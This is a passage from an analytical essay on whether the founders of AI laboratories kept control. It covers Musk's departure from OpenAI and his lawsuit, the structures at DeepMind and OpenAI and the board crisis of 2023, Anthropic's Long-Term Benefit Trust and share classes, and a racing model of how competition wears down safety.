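Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay with the non-profit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asked in early October for two more seats on the non-profit's board, along with promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time and not to poach staff. They never agreed. A donor should secure such terms before giving, and Musk was trying to do so two years late. Brockman's notes from 6 November record that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI says that its other leaders privately considered removing Musk from the board that month and decided against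 it, partly because they thought it would be wrong. The notes also record Musk's complaint that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash. Although he supplied most of the money, the people it supported could decide whether he kept his seat.

Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, where he did have control. He said Tesla was the only company that could pay for the work, but the staff did not want to go. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that he would not stay if his perceived influence did not match his real influence. He resigned on 20 February. That December he wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google.

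Leaving was Musk's last source of leverage, and it failed for the reason Sutskever and Brockman had given. His departure did hurt OpenAI, and Altman testified that it created doubt about whether the organization could raise money at all. But OpenAI found other backers, and after that Musk's money no longer mattered. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, as a for-profit company. In 2025 he offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI, to which he had donated $38 million, and OpenAI turned him down.

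### How often founders keep control

Founders are often replaced as chief executive. The best-known figures come from *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), in which Noam Wasserman of Harvard Business School reported on 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year only 40% still were, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to an initial public offering. Most of those who gave up the job were forced to.

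In an earlier study of 202 internet companies, Wasserman found that founders were more likely to be replaced after they succeeded in finishing the product or raising a new round of money. A company needs different skills once its product is finished, and raising money gives investors the power to insist on them. A later paper, *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), covers 6,130 start-ups. Keeping a founder as chief executive and leaving founders in control of the board were each associated with a company value roughly 17 to 22% lower. This link may not be causal, since investors may demand more control of the companies they value most. The paper came out too late to inform anyone in 2015, but the 2008 figures were already available in the *Harvard Business Review*.

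Wasserman's figures fit Musk's case imperfectly. He counted who held the chief executive's job, which Musk never held at OpenAI, and a founder can lose that job and keep a majority of the votes. The companies in the sample had shareholders, and their founders mostly lost out to investors, whereas Musk lost out to the people who ran the laboratory. Few founders in the sample had Musk's fame or fortune, which should have helped him. But the typical founder owned stock and ran the company every day, and Musk did neither. Since some of these differences favored Musk and others didn't, about even odds of keeping control over three years seems a fair starting estimate, though quite an uncertain one.

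Musk could also draw on his own experience. In 2000, the board of the company that became PayPal replaced him as chief executive. According to OpenAI, he told the other founders in 2017 that he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse the company's 2025 restructuring. None of this would have put Musk back on the board. Even under his own legal theory, a donor could hold the charity to its purpose but not direct it.

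Musk told the jury that he had never sought lasting control. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* reports him saying that if he was providing almost all the money for a for-profit, "it seems like initial control would make sense", and that new investors would then dilute him. He thought his co-founders had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as much of the equity as possible for themselves. According to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026), he said that he had known about the early for-profit discussions but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a non-profit.

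OpenAI's witnesses described Musk as unwilling to share power. Altman said he had worked with enough start-ups to know that leaders rarely give up control of a successful company, KION reported. Altman also said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to control of OpenAI if he died, Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after the co-founders refused him absolute control, and that he thought Musk was going to hit him, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk was going to hit me, OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

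The documents from the time are better evidence than any of this testimony, though they don't fully support either side. They show that Musk favoured a for-profit in 2017. In notes of a call that September, he is looking for a way to turn the non-profit into an "essentially philanthropic" company while keeping the non-profit "in some form". The simplest reading is that he objected to a for-profit he did not control. He also heard about the next plan early. In March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was considering investments with a capped return, and a year later Altman sent him a draft of the announcement.

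But Musk had some grounds for feeling misled. Two days after the September email, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the non-profit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. Six weeks later, Brockman wrote in his notes that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a for-profit within three months "then it was a lie". He added that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" and that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that the two men were worrying about whether to accept Musk's terms, which they never accepted, and that nobody lied to him. The full notes partly support this, since they show that both men were undecided. They also show that by November Musk no longer knew what his co-founders wanted.

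On 18 May, after two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which left these questions unresolved. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form. They therefore never considered whether Musk's gifts had bound OpenAI to anything. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the gifts carried no conditions. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

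### An inferable failure

Musk's premise failed completely. By February 2018 he had neither formal nor effective control of OpenAI. He had threatened to withdraw his money, demanded more seats and attempted a merger, but none of these restored his control.

It is hard to know whether Musk held the premise in 2015, because the signs that he expected to steer OpenAI come from 2017 and later. He agreed to one vote in five without complaint, and he may have wanted power to be spread widely, even if that limited his own. But he also promised to underwrite a billion-dollar budget and asked for nothing that would let him influence how OpenAI spent it. He must have either assumed that the others would defer to him or not thought about it, and either way he didn't test the premise.

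Nobody is known to have warned Musk in writing before the launch that he would lose control, but he could have inferred the risk. Altman told him in an email on 20 November 2015 that two other directors could outvote him. A founder had about even odds of keeping the top job for three years, according to Wasserman's figures, and Musk had lost such a job himself. An hour with a charity lawyer would also have established that his donations gave him no rights over the board.

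Sutskever and Brockman did better. They admitted they had been careless for most of 2017, but they gave a written warning before the decision was final and then acted on it. The accuracy of the warning is unknown and will probably remain so, because Musk never got the control they predicted he would keep.

Altman's argument did not require Musk in particular to keep control. Three of the four men who had negotiated the for-profit were still at OpenAI in 2018, so the control premise held to that extent. But two of them, Brockman and Sutskever, had written only months earlier that they did not understand what Altman wanted.

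## Keeping control through legal structure: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

When Sutskever and Brockman rejected Musk's terms in 2017, they hoped to design a different structure in which nobody could become a dictator. DeepMind's founders had already relied on such a structure for three years, and Anthropic's founders later built their own. These plans depended on a board, a contract or a trust, rather than any particular founder or donor, to keep control despite financial pressure and opposition from staff.

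### Formal and real authority

Economists have a standard account of how someone with the legal right to make a decision can lose control of it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In its model, a principal, such as a board, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a chief executive, investigates the options. Either may fail to learn what the options are worth. If the principal learns, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent learns, she approves the one he prefers, because choosing without his information could lead to a worse result. He then has real authority, even though she had the right to overrule him.

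Let *E* be the probability that the board is informed and *e* the probability that the chief executive is. The chief executive gets his way with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

A board that meets a few times a year might understand one decision in ten well enough to make it, while the chief executive understands nine in ten. He then makes the decisions that he understands and the board doesn't, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them, and the board makes 10%. If the directors worked hard enough to raise *E*, the share they understand, to 0.5, his share would fall to 45% without any change in legal rights.

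How much this matters depends on how far the board and the chief executive want the same things. Let *α* be the fraction of its best possible payoff that the board gets when the chief executive's preferred option goes ahead. The board can then expect a fraction *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* of that best payoff, ignoring the effort of becoming informed. With the first set of figures, this is 83% if *α* is 0.9 and 26% if *α* is 0.2. A board can therefore be nearly powerless for years without anyone noticing, because its weakness has little effect on its payoff until its aims and the chief executive's diverge.

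Their basic model has no resignations, though Aghion and Tirole note that a right to quit would come in naturally if the principal's choice could badly hurt the agent. For AI laboratories this may be the most important part. Suppose a board values its laboratory at 60 under the present chief executive and at 100 under a better one, provided the staff stay. If they follow the old chief executive out of the door, what remains is worth 10. When the chance of a walkout is *p*, dismissing him is worth

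100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 100 − 90*p*,

which beats 60 only if *p* is below about 44%.

Staff who resign usually give up their salaries and shares, so *p* might be 20%, and dismissal would be worth 82. If a partner company that already supplies the laboratory's computers offers to hire everyone on the same pay, *p* might rise to 80%. Dismissal would then be worth 28, and a sensible board would keep the chief executive. The board has the same right to dismiss him in both cases, but the partner's offer changes the result without the partner casting a vote, and the partner may never have to hire anyone.

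### DeepMind's promises from Google

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they got Google to agree to an ethics and safety board and to promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, which gave the board control of any general AI that DeepMind might build. Neither company has published the agreement.

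Accounts of what happened to the board differ. In the usual version, it met once, in August 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk as host, and never met again after he helped found a competitor that December. But one person close to the discussions told the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the board had never convened. On either account, it did not supervise DeepMind's research.

The founders then tried to get a stronger structure, according to the same Wall Street Journal article by Parmy Olson. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told employees that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a label with no legal meaning. Later they sought to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that charities often use. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what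 they were trying to build. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have kept funding the research in return for an exclusive licence, on condition that it kept the technology out of weapons and surveillance. DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for the split, but in April 2021 it told staff that Google had ended the talks.

Google had little reason to agree. It already owned DeepMind, and under the proposal it would have kept funding the company while giving up control. DeepMind had no other source of money on that scale. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders' bargaining position had been strongest in January 2014, when Facebook was also bidding. After the sale they could still threaten to quit, but Google would have kept the company, its research and most of its staff. Musk made a similar mistake at OpenAI by asking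 for board seats after giving his money.

The military promise lasted longer. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles, which ruled out weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. The staff had won a public, company-wide commitment without any legal agreement. According to TIME, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, some 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to drop its military customers. This time Google did not give way. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list of forbidden uses from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. That December the US military began offering its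 personnel Gemini, the model his laboratory builds.

The founders lost the protection they had wanted, but it is hard to say whether Google broke the 2014 promise. Its wording is secret, the parties may have agreed to drop it, and "DeepMind's technology" stopped being separate in 2023, when Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

Hassabis's position is a complication, since he now runs the merged laboratory and probably has more influence over Google's AI than the ethics board would ever have had. Aghion and Tirole would call this real authority without formal authority. One condition they describe is that a superior gains a reputation for leaving subordinates alone on decisions that matter little to her, while stepping in on the important ones. This fits DeepMind's first years well, when Google left it largely free because its research had little effect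 on the business. That kind of freedom gives no protection once the technology becomes valuable, which is the situation the founders had wanted the board for. Hassabis may also have changed his mind about military work. If so, Google never needed to overrule him, and a contract would not have helped much, because the people with a reason to enforce it no longer wanted to.

The control premise failed at DeepMind, and the failure was *inferable*. No written warning to the founders about these terms has surfaced. Musk objected to Google as the buyer but made no prediction about the ethics board. The record of similar promises was mixed. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times in 1981, he accepted independent directors with a say over the editor's job, but the editor, Harold Evans, was out of the job within about a year. When Murdoch's News Corporation bought the Wall Street Journal in 2007, it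 accepted a committee to protect the paper's editor. The editor resigned four months after the takeover, and the committee learned of it too late to act. Disney, however, largely kept its 2006 promises to leave Pixar's way of working alone.

Pixar's independence was making Disney money, though, while the editors' independence was an obstacle to the new owner. DeepMind's safeguards were like the editors', because the founders meant them for when Google's interests conflicted with safety. The only people likely to sue over a breach were the sellers, who had become Google's employees. An hour spent asking who would enforce the agreement, and who would pay for it, would probably have revealed the problem. Hassabis may still have been right to sell, since he needed the funding and the other offers might have come with no promises.

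### OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI's capped-profit company of 2019 looked much stronger on paper. The non-profit controlled the company and had no owner above it. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could pay out no more than $1 billion. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed an agreement that the mission came before their returns. OpenAI later advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

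In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Brockman; Sutskever, by then chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining members had not agreed on replacements, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

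On Friday 17 November the four fired Altman on a video call. In their public statement they gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision at almost the same moment it was announced. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed.

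On Saturday investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Employees had a direct interest in his return too, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, now looked doubtful. The directors asked Dario Amodei to lead OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, but he declined.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

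By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman had to stay off the board for the time being and accept an outside investigation. The investigators reported a breakdown in trust between him and the old board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

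The directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman. They kept formal control throughout but lost effective control in a weekend, much as in the numerical example. Microsoft had no board seat or vote, but it had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so staff who moved there could have continued the same work. Microsoft's job offer made leaving easy, and the staff letter threatening to resign made it safe, because nobody had to go alone.

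A board willing to lose the laboratory could, in principle, have ignored the threat. Toner reportedly told executives that OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with its mission. But a walkout would have destroyed little, because the people and the research would have moved to a company with no non-profit board. For the directors, the 10 in the example may therefore have been a negative number.

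The board's lack of information had weakened it well before that Friday. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever tried to inform them with a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, much of it based on material from Murati. At the 2026 trial, several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). But in 2023 the directors told the staff hardly any of this. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the listener can verify, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. The phrase "not consistently candid" was very soft information for the staff, who could verify little of it.

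Some people blame the execution more than the structure. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) summarises Karen Hao's account in *Empire of AI*, in which Sutskever and Murati moved too slowly and failed to win over key executives. Altman's chance of returning was below 50% on prediction markets for much of those five days, so informed people did not think the result inevitable. The dismissal might plausibly have held if the board had given a detailed explanation on the first day and had a respected successor ready, so the outcome does not prove that no board could have won. Still, Altman's 2015 argument needed a board that could decide how the world would use the most powerful technology ever built. A board falls far short of that if it can replace its chief executive only when four people with other jobs plan his removal without a mistake.

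### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation without caps on returns. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

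The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
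- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake, so that right will not be diluted when OpenAI sells stock to the public, as it intends to do. In May 2026, investors valued the company at $852 billion, and it was on course for what The Philadelphia Inquirer described as possibly one of the largest listings in history.

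The weak point is who exercises these rights. When the restructuring closed, every member of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Directors are unlikely to use their power of dismissal against themselves. The company's staff also still know far more than the committee does about any model the committee might want to stop, and they own shares that would fall in value if it did. Fortune (2026) reports that the corporate-law scholar Jesse Fried does not think the restructuring solved the underlying problem.

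### What the non-profit kept

OpenAI's original structure still achieved something. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, two state attorneys general could insist in 2025 that the non-profit keep control, and the non-profit ended up with one of the largest endowments in the world. An ordinary start-up would have owed the public no shares, and no attorney general would have had a reason to look at its plans. The old board also won concessions when it gave way in 2023. One of its members stayed, Altman lost his board seat for almost four months, and he did not choose the new directors by himself.

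The objection is right about the money and the law. A promise to use assets for charity proved fairly durable because officials outside the company could enforce it. The attorneys general did not need the support of OpenAI's staff and had no shares to lose, so the threat that defeated the board did not work on them. Founders who want a structure to last might conclude that anyone with the power to veto decisions should not depend on the organisation for anything.

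But the attorneys general were protecting a charity's assets and purpose, and they do not decide which models to train or release. For those decisions, OpenAI depends on the Foundation's board and its safety committee. There is no public case of the committee halting an important release against the wishes of Altman and most of the staff without later being overruled. Such a case would be good evidence that the control premise holds in part.

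The premise failed for the board that OpenAI had from 2019 to 2023, and again the failure could have been inferred in advance. No one appears to have predicted in writing before March 2019 that staff and an investor would together overrule the board. Sutskever and Brockman came close in 2017, when they warned that a company on its way to general AI would matter more than any individual, but they applied the point to themselves and not to directors. OpenAI created the capped-profit company to give employees a financial stake and to attract a partner rich enough to pay for computers, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019. Both groups would gain from growth, and both could hurt the laboratory by withdrawing. The directors had neither money nor skills that OpenAI needed. Nobody could fairly have been expected to foresee how quickly the board would lose control, but the plan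 already gave employees and the investor more leverage than the directors had.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had better evidence than their predecessors about keeping control through legal structure. They had worked at OpenAI, and news that Google had refused DeepMind its independence came out in May 2021, a week before they announced their company. In response, they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic described the trust publicly two months before Altman's dismissal, so the dismissal did not prompt it.

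Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of five members who have no financial interest in the company and can select and remove some of its directors through a special class of shares, Class T. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who worked on the design, sets out a gradual handover in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, and the trust is meant to ensure that some of them want to do so.

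Anthropic's design fixes one fault in OpenAI's, which let Altman and Brockman sit on the board that was supposed to supervise them. Anthropic's executives are not trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. The design does less to keep the trustees informed. They have other careers and act through directors who are also part-time, though they are entitled to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

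#### A majority for 38 days

The trust took a long time to use its full power. On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. They held four of the board's seven seats. The other three trust appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, which ended the majority after 38 days.

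According to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. As chief executive, Dario Amodei breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway. On most other questions, he could have decided a tied vote. Nothing suggests that he arranged this, and the trust had the formal power to end it at any time by filling the seat but had not used it.

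#### Who can change the trust

Critics have worried most that stockholders could change the trust. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority could do so without the trustees' consent, and it did not publish the threshold. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the company has not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. Two years later loops read the certificate of incorporation and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. The trust's share could be converted into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Any mechanism for dismantling the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point.

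Allowing an override is defensible. Fried and his co-authors argue that guardians whom nobody can remove may hurt investors and also bring about the reverse of what they were appointed to achieve. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. Five trustees with a permanent hold over a leading AI company could make terrible decisions, and somebody should be able to stop them. But it is hard to find someone whose interests differ from those of the people the trust is meant to restrain.

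Anthropic settled on a way to keep control when it prepared to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds details of how they work.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
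| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust does not pick | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
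| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' share is new. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the purpose was to shield them from outside shareholders. New stock cannot dilute the share, and the founders keep its votes even if they give away nearly all their other holdings. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

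This is strong protection against pressure from the stock market, because public shareholders cannot choose even one director without the founders. It may be weaker protection against the founders themselves than what came before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's charter gives them the votes to do what OpenAI's chief executive and his staff did in November 2023, when they beat the board by threatening to leave.

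One can defend that as realistic, because the founders and staff would have the effective power in any showdown, and a legal way to use it spares the company a week of chaos. But the trust then protects the mission mainly from investors. If the founders and most employees came to want something unsafe, perhaps because a rival was ahead or because their shares had made them rich, the trustees could only try to persuade them.

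The trustees may also not be the right people to notice a problem. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can therefore act only by choosing directors and giving advice.

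#### An untested structure

The trust and Anthropic's management have not yet had a public conflict, so the control premise is *undecided* in this case. Appointing respected directors whom the founders were glad to have does not test it, just as OpenAI's quiet years before 2023 did not test its board. The premise would be tested if the trust's directors forced a decision on unwilling founders. Amazon and Google have no votes, but they supply much of Anthropic's computing power and could have influence without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

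People who want the trust to work have suggested some simple ways to prepare for that day. The trust could hire full-time staff whom Anthropic cannot dismiss, which would raise the *E* in Aghion and Tirole's formula. Dario Amodei could tell employees, before any dispute, that he would not manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him, and that they should not either. This would not bind anyone, but it would make an employee letter with 700 signatures harder to organise.

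If the trust does fail, the grade will depend on which decision is being judged. In 2021, the founders could have inferred the danger from DeepMind's failed talks and from what they had seen at OpenAI. Taking the structure to the stock market in 2026 would be a *warned failure*, because by then critics had published the objection and OpenAI's board had shown how such a contest can end.

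## Expecting rivals not to respond

A board that fully controls its own laboratory still can't decide what other laboratories do. Altman's 2015 argument depended on Google carrying on much as before once OpenAI existed. Later plans relied on rivals to do more. Anthropic's founders expected other companies to copy their safeguards. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to build AGI, which helps only if the two can still trust each other by then. Someone could accept any one of these three assumptions and doubt the other two.

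### DeepMind's reported counteroffers

Brockman did not want OpenAI to join a race. On 22 November 2015, while drafting its announcement, he wrote to Musk that he hoped they would "enter the field as a neutral group", collaborate widely, and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any particular company winning.

That hope was in doubt before the announcement was out. On the morning of 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI the next day "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people had been cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. He wanted to raise everyone's pay immediately by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

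Altman was passing on hearsay, and the surviving emails don't show that DeepMind made the offers. But Brockman wrote in February 2016 that the day after the launch, OpenAI had raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Bidding for staff is different from building AI faster, but DeepMind apparently saw OpenAI as a threat from the first day, and OpenAI paid its staff more as a result.

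That same month Musk told his co-founders that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to work with "a high sense of urgency". A few days later he approved higher pay, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He responded to a strong rival by spending more and hurrying. Expecting rivals not to respond meant assuming that Google's managers would react differently, although they had far more money and at least as much to lose. Nothing in the emails suggests that Musk or anyone else asked what Google would do about OpenAI.

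### How a race wears down safety

Two years before the launch, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had modeled how competition might affect caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

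A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners, so a team gains little by skipping precautions when *µ* is large.

Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both have a safety of 0.8, and neither knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster is now 0.01 more likely in those cases, so it loses 0.005. The cut leaves it better off, and the other team reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety of 0.5, where the gain and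 loss from another 0.01 cut are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it loses just 0.002 from the same cut. The teams keep cutting until they reach a safety of 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%.

In general, the teams settle at

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

Information makes things worse, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety is Δ / *e*, so a lead of 0.3 buys a safety of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

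| What teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

AI companies publish their test scores, so the rows in which teams know everyone's capability are probably closest to real life.

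How much risk a new laboratory adds depends heavily on how many serious ones there would be anyway. At full enmity and with no information, a second team raises the risk from zero to 50%, while a fifth raises it only from 75% to 80%. Brockman's hope of neutrality also makes sense in this model, because the risk depends on *e* × *n*. A third team whose arrival halved everyone's enmity would cut the risk from 50% to 33%. Enmity would have to fall by more than a third for the third team to lower the risk, however, and Musk's emails are evidence against such a fall. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.

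The percentages are illustrative, and the model omits a lot. It doesn't include time, so it can't show whether a new team makes AI arrive sooner. It assigns capability at random, so a team can't respond to a rival by spending more, which is half of what the rivals premise is about. The teams compete once, for a single prize, with no regulators and no small accidents to learn from. The effect of extra teams also reverses in one case. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, more teams can make the outcome safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

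### Reactions that rivals explained themselves

Many new AI laboratories entered the field after 2015, but timing alone is poor evidence that each was founded in response to the last. The rival's own explanation, or a report from inside the company, is better evidence.

Google is the best-documented case. By 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept from the public. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In January the newspaper reported that Google had created a fast track for fairness and ethics reviews of its products and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said of Google in February that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

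In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A month later he said in a television interview that he would create a "third option" to OpenAI and Google. The project became xAI. His reasoning was the same as Altman's in 2015, except that he was now worried about OpenAI as well as Google. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

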